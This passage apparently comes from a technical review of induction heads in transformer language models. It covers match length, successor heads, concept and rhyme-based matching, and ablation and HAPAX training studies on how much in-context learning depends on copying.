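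With ordinary keys, induction therefore seems to require one head to use another head's output, but not necessarily two layers. The lower bound that Sanford and colleagues proved still holds, because it covers heads that work in parallel. Whether the recurrent design counts as one layer depends on how "layer" is defined.

A reader of the study objected that a model could infer the block length from each sequence and then copy from that distance. Varying the training blocks wouldn't prevent this, and the circuit for variable lags in the previous section does something similar. The experimenter agreed that the data alone can't rule this out, and relied on attention patterns and ablations instead. Inserting a token partway through a sequence would also test this, because it changes the distance but leaves most of the matches intact.

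### How much variety leads to induction?

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analysed how varied the training data must be. In their task, a trigger token t occurs twice, and the model must output the token o that followed it the first time:

(ℓ filler tokens) t o (ℓ filler tokens) t

Both stretches of filler in a training sequence have the same length, so the position of the second trigger determines the position of o. If ℓ = 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and o is at position 5. In general, if the second trigger is at position $T$, then o is at $(T+1)/2$. A model can learn this rule without ever matching the trigger. Adding two tokens to the front of the sequence would reveal this, because the second trigger would move to position 11 and the rule would point to position 6, while o would be at position 7.

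They used a simplified one-layer model whose input at each position already includes the previous token, so that it could learn either strategy. For this model, they proved that the outcome of training depends on what they call the max-sum ratio:

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell},$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with filler length $\ell$. The ratio is 1 if all sequences have the same length. It is about 0.27 if lengths 3 to 8 are equally common, and 0.20 for lengths 10 to 15, so longer sequences help even when the range is no wider. Below a certain threshold the model learns induction. If the ratio is too high, it learns the shortcut and fails on some sequences with unequal stretches of filler.

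This is because each filler length teaches the model a different link between two positions, while every length strengthens the same link between a trigger and the token after it. Varying the filler length therefore weakens the positional signal but not the matching signal. More possible triggers work against induction because they divide the matching signal among them. The threshold falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of triggers.

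Experiments supported the theory. A wider range of training lengths generally raised accuracy on sequences with unequal stretches, and many of the remaining errors were copies from the position the shortcut pointed to. A three-layer transformer with MLPs, trained by a standard procedure, showed the same trend, though with a less abrupt transition.

The proof assumes absolute position embeddings and a single large gradient step for each of two weight matrices. Kawata and colleagues leave relative encodings, which most current language models use, to future work. Relative encodings make copying from a fixed distance easier to express, so the threshold may well differ for them.

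### When position works better than matching

To copy some inputs correctly, a model must use position. In a run of 300 b's, all stretches of the same length are identical, so matching even a very long string of tokens doesn't show how many b's are left to copy. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models that copied random strings almost perfectly often failed on long runs of one letter. Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's.

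Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, varied the amount of repetition by repeating a block of 4 to 10 tokens until the input was 1,000 tokens long, then changing some tokens at random. In all three frontier models they tested this way, copying became less accurate as more of the blocks stayed intact. This would be expected if the models search for similar recent context and sometimes find the wrong copy, but accuracy alone doesn't show how many tokens they match.

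Guo and colleagues also trained two-layer models that could copy by position. The first layer could represent each token's distance from a start marker by its remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. The second layer could then find the source token by its remainders. Distances of 23 and 5,028 have identical remainders because they differ by 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005.

The models were trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters. On random strings of 2,008 to 5,000 letters, they got every letter right 98 percent of the time on average. At 5,008 letters, the average fell to 0.4 percent. Matching recent letters would not explain a failure at exactly that length, so the drop is strong evidence that these models copied by position.

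### The next item in a known order

Sequences such as "1 2 3" or "March April May" have a predictable next item that hasn't occurred before, so an induction head has nothing to copy. A model could continue them with either of two rules:

- *Next in the known order* needs only the last term. After "May" comes "June", whatever came before it.
- *Add the last difference* needs the last two terms. After "2 4 6", it gives 6 + (6 − 4) = 8.

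Both rules give 4 after "1 2 3", so counting in ones can't show which of them a model uses.

A term can also span several tokens. Llama-2 splits numbers into digits, so the last two tokens of "96, 98, 100," are a 0 and a comma, while the last two terms with their commas take up at least seven tokens. A model that could see only the last two tokens could not apply either rule here.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found attention heads that apply the first rule. When a successor head attends to "Monday", it raises the logit of "Tuesday", even if "Tuesday" appears nowhere in the input, because the order is stored in the model's weights. To identify these heads, they passed single tokens through the embedding, the first MLP and the head's output-value circuit, then checked whether the true successor got a higher logit than the other members of its series. They counted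 a head as a successor head if it passed for more than half of the numbers, days, months, letters and similar tokens they tried. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

The heads seem to use a partly shared representation of order. In Pythia-1.4B, the representations of tokens such as "2", "32" and "February" share a component that stands for a position ending in 2. Changing such a component often changed the head's output, so that "fifth" could lead to "eighth" instead of "sixth". This didn't work for days or letters.

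Successor heads also matter in ordinary text. In numbered references such as "[1] … [2] … [", for example, an induction head that matches the bracket would favour 1 or 2, while a successor head can attend to the 2 and promote 3. Gould and colleagues collected 64 examples of numbered lists and removed the direct contribution of each head to the output, one head at a time. In all 64, removing the successor head's contribution lowered the logit of the right answer the most. The same head also helped to complete acronyms, so incrementing is not its only function.

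### Circuits for numbers and months

A successor head needs only one term, but the model still has to recognise that it should continue a sequence. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied how GPT-2 small does this. Their prompts placed numerals, number words or months in short sentences, such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March", and stopped before the next item. They then removed heads from the circuit they had found and measured how far the model's preference for the next item over the last one fell:

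| Head | What it attends to | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Other items of the same type | −28% | −19% | – |
| 4.4 | Neighbouring items, if they are in order | −33% | −34% | −73% |
| 7.11 | Recent items more than earlier ones | −42% | −45% | −45% |
| 9.1 | Mainly the last item | −35% | −28% | −43% |

Head 9.1 behaves like a successor head, but the MLP in the same layer may contribute more to the prediction. Removing that MLP reduced performance by more than 90 percent, and in most examples the model's intermediate prediction changed to the next item only after the MLP. Lan and colleagues suspect that the MLP computes the next item and that head 9.1 reinforces the answer or serves as a backup.

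The behavior of head 4.4 suggests that the circuit uses more than one item. When the researchers shuffled the numerals but kept the months in sequence, the head linked the months to each other but did not link the numerals. GPT-2 small may therefore compare several items to detect a sequence, then use only the last one to find the answer.

Other models don't all divide the work in this way. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models with about a billion active parameters on five-item sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers. The models got 76 to 81 percent right. Xu chose the five likeliest successor heads in each model from their attention to the last item, then removed them:

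- In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell by 38 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers cost 21 points on average, but the results varied widely.
- In OLMo 1B, accuracy fell by 81 points, to about zero. All five heads were in the first layer, where removing random heads already cost 58 points.
- In OLMoE, accuracy fell by only 2 points. Removing the previous-token heads instead cost 58 points.

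An attention pattern that looks right for the task is thus weak evidence that a head performs it. Another reason the OLMoE result is hard to interpret is that removing the same previous-token heads also lowered the score by 38 points on a task about which person lives in which city, so these heads probably do something more general than continuing sequences.

### Do models add the last difference?

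Arithmetic progressions with different steps can test whether a model uses only the last term. "5 7 9" and "3 6 9" both end in 9, but the first continues with 11 and the second with 12. A model that gets both right must have used something before the last term.

Llama-2-7B can continue sequences with steps of 2, 3, 10 and 100. Lan and colleagues removed the attention heads in the circuits they had found for numerals, number words and months, about 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024 heads in each case. The model then failed on 96 to 100 percent of prompts with these larger steps, compared with 4 to 28 percent after they removed 100 other heads at random. The model therefore seems to use some of the same heads for counting in ones and in larger steps. But removing so many heads is an imprecise test, and it also left the model almost unable to add and subtract two-digit numbers.

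The attention patterns are compatible with a two-term rule. In "100 200 300", one head attends from the 3 to the 2, the digit that differs. In Xu's sequences, where every item is one token, the strongest candidate head in Pythia put 91 percent of its attention on the second-to-last item. In both cases the head could be fetching the earlier term to compute a difference, or checking that the items form a sequence.

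A model could also continue "2 4 6" and "10 20 30" because they are common enough for it to have learned their order, just as it learned the months. It would then need the earlier terms only to identify the list.

None of these experiments changed only the second-to-last term and measured the effect on the answer. Irregular sequences would allow a sharper test. After "1 5 7", adding the last difference gives 9, adding the first difference gives 11, and adding the average difference gives 10. If the model adds the last difference, replacing the 5 with a 4 should change the answer from 9 to 10. If it adds the average, the answer should stay at 10. Patching in the internal values for the 4 could then show which heads carry that term to the final position. Lan and colleagues leave to future work the related question of whether a model computes "+2" and "×2" differently, since "2 4" could continue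 with either 6 or 8.

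## Short and long matches in pretrained language models

Layer 5 of GPT-2 small has two induction heads with different match lengths, so no single match length describes that layer or the whole model. Head 5.5 attends strongly to the right successor when only the current token matches, while head 5.1 usually needs at least two matching tokens.

### Two heads in the same layer

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found this difference while examining all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the layer's 12 heads. Each autoencoder learns directions called features, about 20 of which are active at a time in layer 5. Many features are easy to interpret. For example, one feature in a two-layer model is active when "black" was followed by "board"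 earlier in the text and has just appeared again, so "board" should come next.

Each head contributes 64 numbers to the combined output, so every feature direction $d_i$ also splits into 12 parts, one per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

The researchers looked at the ten features with the largest shares for each head. Head 5.1 had features that were active on sequences of the form "A B C … A B", where at least two tokens before C match. For head 5.5, one matching token was usually enough.

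Ten features per head, judged by eye, can suggest a hypothesis but not establish it. Kissane and colleagues therefore ran four tests that don't use the autoencoder:

| Test | Head 5.1 | Head 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the right successor on random tokens | Rises from below 0.3 to above 0.7 when two or more tokens match | Already about 0.7 for short matches, then rises somewhat |
| Direct effect on the right token's logit | Rises sharply for longer matches | Roughly constant |
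| Strong attention on a sample of training text | Mostly after matches of two or more tokens | Mostly after one-token matches |
| Attention after cutting real long matches to one token | Falls from 0.55 to 0.05 | Remains at 0.43 |

The last test took real passages of the form "A B C … A B" and replaced an A with a random token, so that only B still matched. In the soft-matching circuit, each matching token multiplies the odds of attending to a position by $e^\beta$. The odds for head 5.1 fell from about 1.2 to 0.05, a factor of 23, which would correspond to a weight of about 3.1 on the second token. This estimate is rough because it treats averages as single cases.

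The result on training text is more informative about head 5.1 than about head 5.5. One-token matches are far more common in text than longer ones, so even a head with no preference would attend mostly to one-token matches, as head 5.5 does. Head 5.1 attends mostly to longer matches, so it must be selective.

In the two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied, both induction heads made longer matches. In GPT-2 small, one head seems to respond to one-token matches while another needs longer ones. GPT-2 Medium, a larger model from the same family, shows signs of the same division on random tokens. Together, GPT-2 small's two heads could blend context lengths in something like the way *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* describes for a single head. Only head 5.5 would strongly promote the successor after a one-token match, but both heads would after a longer match, so the model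 would give the successor a higher probability.

These labels describe each head's main function. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small have at least two unrelated functions.

Longer matches also attract more attention in Mistral 7B. According to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, 107 of the model's 1,024 heads gave a token that followed a one-token match at least three times the attention they usually give at that distance. For longer matches, attention rose by a further factor of at least 1.5 in 101 of these heads, stayed flat in five and fell in one.

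Averaged over all heads, attention was 1.7 times the usual level after one matching token, 3.8 times after two, and 4.6 times after three or more. The second matching token increased attention much more than any further ones did. The heads may still use the third token, because a head that already puts most of its attention on the right place can't increase it much more.

### Heads that choose between successors

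When a token has appeared several times, a head can also use context to select among the tokens that followed it. Saanum and Schulz gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase repeated seven times. When they scrambled the tokens in one of the repetitions, two of the heads almost stopped attending to that repetition.

The next test used three scrambled versions of the phrase, each shown three times, in a mixed order such as P Q P R Q R P Q R. One head attended to all versions at first. After three phrases, it began to attend mainly to the tokens that had followed the current token in earlier copies of the same version.

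Saanum and Schulz interpret this as learning, perhaps driven by prediction errors. Part of it has a simpler explanation. In the order above, the first, second and fourth phrases have no earlier copy of the same version, so even a head with a fixed matching rule could not attend to the right context for them.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, designed a harder task. It starts from short chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as these three:

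- α = a b c
- β = b c a
- γ = c b a

A sequence consists of many copies of these chunks in random order. The token after c is a in β but b in γ, so a head that attends equally to every earlier successor of c will divide its attention between right and wrong answers. The actual test used four chunks of eight tokens each. If a token had a different successor in each chunk, equal attention would put only about a quarter of the weight on the right one.

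The next level arranges the chunks into fixed groups and then shuffles the groups. Two of them might be:

| Group | First chunk | Second chunk | Third chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| β α γ | b c a | a b c | c b a |
| γ α β | c b a | a b c | b c a |

After the second chunk, the next token is c in one group and b in the other. The last four tokens are "a a b c" in both, so a model has to use at least the fifth-to-last token to tell the groups apart. It could match five tokens or keep track of which chunk came before.

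Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict sequences at both levels. This suggests that pretrained models can use more context than Farrell's two-layer model, which no longer showed a clear preference when it needed five matching tokens. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Farrell's model saw each stretch only once before the test, while the Qwen2.5 models saw each group up to eight times.

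Induction heads in later layers came to attend to successors from the right context, while those in earlier layers continued to attend to successors from any context. When the researchers removed all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance on the disambiguation task. Removing the same number of other heads did little damage.

The researchers also tested ordinary sentences. One prompt mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge. It then says that after seeing the Alamo, the speaker realised how much they liked "San", where the prompt ends. A later head, 19.3, attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early head, 2.3, attended about equally to both. Over 32 such prompts, the heads that had adapted to the artificial sequences generally attended more to the correct successor.

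A longer exact match couldn't determine the next word in this example, because the word before the last "San" is "liked", which doesn't come before either of the earlier ones. The useful clue is "Alamo", several words back, which the model has to connect with San Antonio. It could have learned that connection from the prompt or during training.

### How the context reaches the head

An induction head can choose the right context only if its queries and keys contain information about that context. To find where this information comes from, Saanum and colleagues trained probes on the output of each attention head to predict whether the current chunk was the same as the one before it. The probes were right more than 90 percent of the time for several heads, which the researchers call context-matching heads.

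One of them, head 13.4 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, looks like an ordinary previous-token head. When the researchers removed it, induction head 14.3 still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose successors from the right context. Under the textbook account, removing a previous-token head should stop later induction heads from finding successors at all.

Some other head must therefore supply head 14.3 with the token just before each position, while head 13.4 supplies information about earlier tokens. Head 13.4 looks back only one position, but it can supply this information if it is the last in a series of previous-token heads, like the pair in Akyürek and colleagues' eight-layer model. Head 14.8 can also supply information about earlier tokens, because it attends to several preceding tokens at once.

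The series is inferred from the attention patterns and the effect of removing one head. The probes test only whether two neighbouring chunks are the same, which is not quite the information an induction head needs to find a matching chunk further back. Still, removing all the context-matching heads harmed both the predictions and the induction heads' selection of the successor much more than removing random heads did. The results were similar in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B.

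### Copying words instead of tokens

The heads described so far copy one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words, even when the tokeniser splits a word into several tokens. They call these concept induction heads, and call the familiar kind token induction heads.

They identified concept heads with a patching test. Suppose the word is "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing":

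1. The clean prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by "w".
2. The corrupted prompt has the same second half, but unrelated random tokens in the first half.
3. The researchers take one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the clean prompt, and insert it at the same position in the corrupted prompt.
4. They measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after the final "w".

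The next token after the patched position is "w". A head that copies only the next token should not raise the probability of "ax", so a head that raises it probably carries information about more of the word. The head's concept copying score is the average increase in probability over 1,024 names and other terms.

To check whether heads might instead copy several tokens in a row regardless of their meaning, Feucht and colleagues replaced the words with random tokens and measured the effect on the second token. In all four models they tested (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B), the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words.

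The two types of head also attend to different tokens. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". Only the last token's position can hold information about the whole word, because earlier positions can't attend to later ones. The usual prefix-matching score would count attention to "ane" as a miss, so it can fail to identify concept heads.

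The division isn't perfect. In Llama-2-7B, head 11.2 has the third-highest token copying score but also attends to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy whatever comes next, whether it is a token or a word.

They then removed each group of heads while the model worked through lists of ten words. Without its strongest token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Without its strongest concept heads, it could still copy random tokens but got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. It could still copy English words when only one group was removed, presumably because the other group was enough. The results for Pythia were less clear.

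Removing 32 token heads made Llama-2-7B paraphrase a sentence it would otherwise have copied word for word. Feucht and colleagues note that most of the changes affected whole phrases, but that the model also replaced some single words with synonyms.

Concept heads seem to copy meanings in a language-independent form. The researchers took the output of about 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". In a follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the concept heads' weights to transform the model's internal vectors. Sums such as "Athens − Greece + China" then gave the right answer ("Beijing") 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent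 for the untransformed vectors.

These results mainly concern what a head copies, and a head could still search for exact token matches. In the patching test, only the repeated random tokens can lead the head back to "waxwing". In the translation task, both lists are numbered, so the "10." before the missing English word also appears before its French counterpart. A head could match that number exactly and then copy the meaning of the French word after it.

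### Matching on rhyme

Induction heads can also make approximate matches. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the attention heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, on a broad range of text. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers also matched similar but not identical items. Some matched words with their translations or antonyms, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item in one list with the first item in another.

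In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so no exact match could have led the head there. To explain why it attended to the line break, the researchers used a method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The method writes the vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features, $x_i \approx \sum_f a_f v_f$ and $x_j \approx \sum_g b_g v_g$. Leaving out small corrections, the attention score then becomes

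$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g\; v_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_g .$$

Each term shows how much a feature at the query position and a feature at the key position together add to the score. In a literal induction head, the largest term would pair "the current token is X" with "this token follows X". In the poem, the largest term paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

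The head copied literally, in that the main feature it read was "the current token is a line break" and the main feature it wrote was "say a line break". After a rhyming word, the head promotes a line break because one followed the earlier rhyme.

Luger and colleagues show this for selected examples and don't report how often such matches occur or how much they improve predictions. Their feature labels are also interpretations. But a related example from Kamath and colleagues includes a causal test. Claude Haiku 3.5 read about "Aunt Sally" and later predicted "Sally" after "Aunt". In the heads that linked the later "Aunt" to the earlier "Sally", the attention score depended partly on a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed this feature from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped copying the name and predicted common names for aunts instead.

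A literal match and a match on meaning can also contribute to the same score. In another prompt, "Aunt Mary Sue" appears first and the text later ends in "Aunt Mary". Kamath and colleagues found one large term that paired "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and another that paired the aunt-or-uncle feature at one position with the same feature at the other. Combinations of the two, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, contributed little. The head therefore adds the contributions of separate matches to its score for "Sue", much as the soft-matching circuit adds up matching tokens.

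Approximate matches may work only over short distances. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* tested Mistral 7B with questions about an item hidden in a long text among three similar items. When the question used the item's exact name, the model was right about nine times in ten, even if the item was 32,000 tokens back. When the question only described the item, as "the pet" might describe "the cat", it was right at least as often at 1,000 tokens but almost never at 32,000.

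### When the attended token is beside the point

In the rhyme example, the reader can see why the line break after "dream" is relevant. Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having had a real laugh, and nothing about the word "a" explains why.

The head often attends from one word to another that doesn't belong with it. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others.

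The text with "Ivory Coast" was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity, before the remark about the laugh. The largest term in the attention score paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambia feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "Chikumbuso" and written the Zambia feature at "a". This is key-composition, as in the textbook induction circuit, except that the earlier head moved information about the topic instead of about the previous token.

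To test this explanation, the researchers changed the country:

| Replacement for Ivory Coast | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka (Zambia's capital) | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The low values for Zambia and Lusaka fit the explanation, because they belong with the Zambia feature. But the median for the other countries is also far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries can't be the full explanation. Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand this head. It isn't an induction head, but it is relevant to match length because an induction head's keys can also contain information from tokens elsewhere in the text.

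### Why counting matched tokens is not enough

In sequences of random tokens, two tokens match only if they are identical, so match length is the number of tokens that agree. In ordinary text, two prefixes can be similar without sharing any tokens. For example, the head treats "gleam" and "dream" as a match, although their match length is zero.

Two candidates with the same match length can also get different scores. Suppose a literal match on "Mary" adds 2 to the score, and a shared aunt-or-uncle feature adds 1. A text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and "Professor Mary Jones", and ends in "Auntie Mary". Both candidates match literally on only "Mary", but "Sue" could score 3 and "Jones" 2. If the text ended in "Aunt Mary" instead, the same scores would look like a two-token match beating a one-token match.

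The same ambiguity affects the corruption test on GPT-2 small. Replacing a matching token with a random one removes both the literal match and any similarity in meaning. The tests on random tokens show that two identical tokens are enough for head 5.1, but not that the tokens have to be identical. Replacing the token with a close synonym instead would show how literal the match has to be. The three-token windows in Redwood Research's two-layer model leave the same question open, because they limit which tokens the heads can use but not how the heads compare them.

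Evidence from Mistral 7B suggests that the difference matters in practice. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* identified 16 heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and compared the occurrences they selected with those that had the longest exact match. The two agreed only about half the time. In about a tenth of the cases, copying from the heads' selection gave the model's own top prediction, while copying from the longest match did not. In roughly 80 percent of these, the token before the heads' selection differed from the token before the current one.

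For example, after "said the" in a novel, the heads attended to a passage hundreds of tokens earlier in which someone speaks "to the sergeant". The words directly before "the" differ, but the two passages share a scene or a person.

This comparison overstates how often exact matches are unimportant, because it includes only cases where the longest match gave a different answer. The study also didn't test whether removing any of these heads changed the prediction. Still, copying from the positions these heads attended to matched the model's prediction more often than any of the text-only rules tested, including one that compared broad classes of words instead of exact tokens.

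## What changes when induction heads are removed or discouraged

Attention patterns show which tokens induction heads attend to, but not how much a model's predictions depend on those heads. Researchers can measure this dependence by removing the heads from a trained model, or by training a model in a way that discourages them from forming. These experiments show that induction heads matter a great deal for repeating text word for word, but researchers disagree about how much they matter for learning a task from examples in the prompt.

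### Removing heads from large models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They removed the 1 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (about 10 in Llama and 23 in InternLM2) or the top 3 percent (about 31 and 69). To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over other text. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

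In one task, the prompt gave ten four-letter sequences with labels. Alternating sequences such as "X H X H" had the label "Foo" and random ones had the label "Bar", and the model had to label a new sequence. In another task, the prompt gave 20 pairs of words, each with one of four labels that depended on the words' categories, such as fruit and animal. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time in the first task and 25 percent in the second.

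| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 77.3% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

An exact one-token match couldn't solve these tasks. Every label follows a colon, so a head that matched only the colon would attend equally to all the earlier labels. To find the right label, the model needs information about what came before the colon.

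The words don't have to match exactly either. In a version with two labels, when the model had to label "mango shark", the prompt never included "mango monkey" as an example. Removing the top 3 percent of heads still cut Llama's accuracy from 99.4 to 69.4 percent, while removing random heads left it at 98.3 percent. One of the induction heads attended from "grape" to words that had followed other kinds of fruit, similar to the approximate matches in Claude Haiku 3.5.

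Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. In Llama, blocking this pattern in the top 1 percent of heads lowered accuracy on the letter task to 65.3 percent, nearly as far as removing the heads did. The induction pattern therefore seems to account for most of what these heads contribute. However, the block kept the heads from attending to any earlier label at the final colon, so the result can't show how they choose between labels.

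The heads also mattered for ordinary language tasks. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much adding ten examples to the prompt improved accuracy. When Llama had to tell subjective from objective sentences, removing the top 1 percent of heads cut this improvement by 63.8 percent, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8 percent. On a hate-speech task, though, the induction heads mattered no more than random ones.

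### Heads that represent the task

The random heads in this control would seldom have been important for few-shot tasks (tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt). Induction heads might seem more important by comparison because some of them also have another function that helps with these tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this possibility in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

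They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself, such as "give the capital of this country". To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then inserted that average while the model processed prompts whose answers had been shuffled among the examples, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

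The top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score overlapped little, and in seven models not at all. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed 1 to 20 percent of the heads of one type while sparing the top 2 percent of the other.

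In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it considerably. Much of the damage in earlier experiments may therefore have come from removing heads that have both functions. Crosbie and Shutova did not control for this overlap, so their results don't show that matching alone drives few-shot learning.

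The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, though. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads by their effect on few-shot answers, but selected induction heads by where they attend on random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Leaving heads that have both functions intact also preserves any contribution they make by matching.

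Induction heads mattered more for a different measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th token of a text. In models with more than about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues used the same measure when they linked induction heads to in-context learning, and the difference in measures explains much of the apparent disagreement.

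In Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

How a model is built also affects how much it depends on induction. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary 36-layer model of 3 billion parameters with two alternatives. One started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers during training. The other applied the same block of eight layers twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

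In all three models, function-vector heads again mattered more for few-shot tasks, and induction heads mattered more for the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th token. However, removing larger shares of the induction heads reduced both few-shot performance and this fall in loss more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

With 9 percent of heads removed, the damage from losing induction heads increased with the token's position in the text, while the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off. Late in the text, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one, so models of similar size can depend on matching to different degrees. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

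### Training without credit for repetition

Removing heads from a trained model can't show whether the model needed them to learn its other abilities. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, trained a model without counting its predictions of repeated sequences in the loss. They call the method HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

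The model reads the whole text, but some tokens don't count towards its loss. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the excluded positions are

$$M = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}.$$

In "The cat sat nicely. The cat sat quietly", the second "cat" and "sat" don't count because "The cat" and "cat sat" have already occurred, but "quietly" does count. The rule excludes correct copies after matches of any length, since a longer match always includes a match on the last token. The experiment therefore tests exact copying in general, not a particular match length.

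Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each for 20,000 steps, one with this rule and one without. The rule excluded 31.7 percent of tokens. That share is an upper limit on how often exact matching could have given the right answer, because a token such as "of" may have had many different successors. A model could also predict some repeated pairs, such as "of the", without using the earlier text.

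The rule suppressed copying. On blocks of 25 random tokens, the HAPAX model's accuracy at completing the second copy was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. In a stricter version, which also excluded pairs of similar tokens, accuracy was 89 percent lower. Performance changed by a statistically significant amount on 19 of 28 tasks whose answer appeared in the prompt, and it declined on 17 of those 19.

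Tasks that required a new answer gave mixed but often better results:

| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense of a verb | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| Capital of a country | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Next item in a series | 10.7% | 27.6% |
| Topic of a news story | 34.5% | 7.4% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 64.1% | 15.8% |

Of the differences across 26 such tasks and eight translation tasks, 21 were significant, and the HAPAX model did better on 13 of them. In translation, it did better for seven of the eight languages, and the difference was significant for four of those seven. This fits the earlier evidence that concept heads, which copy whole words, matter more for translation than heads that copy single tokens.

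The HAPAX model did worst on tasks with few possible answers, where the right one had often appeared in the examples. When Şahin and colleagues used only examples whose answers differed from the right one, the HAPAX model was ahead in 20 of 21 significant comparisons. But this version gives that model an advantage. If there are only two labels, every example has the wrong one, which will push a model that tends to copy toward the wrong answer.

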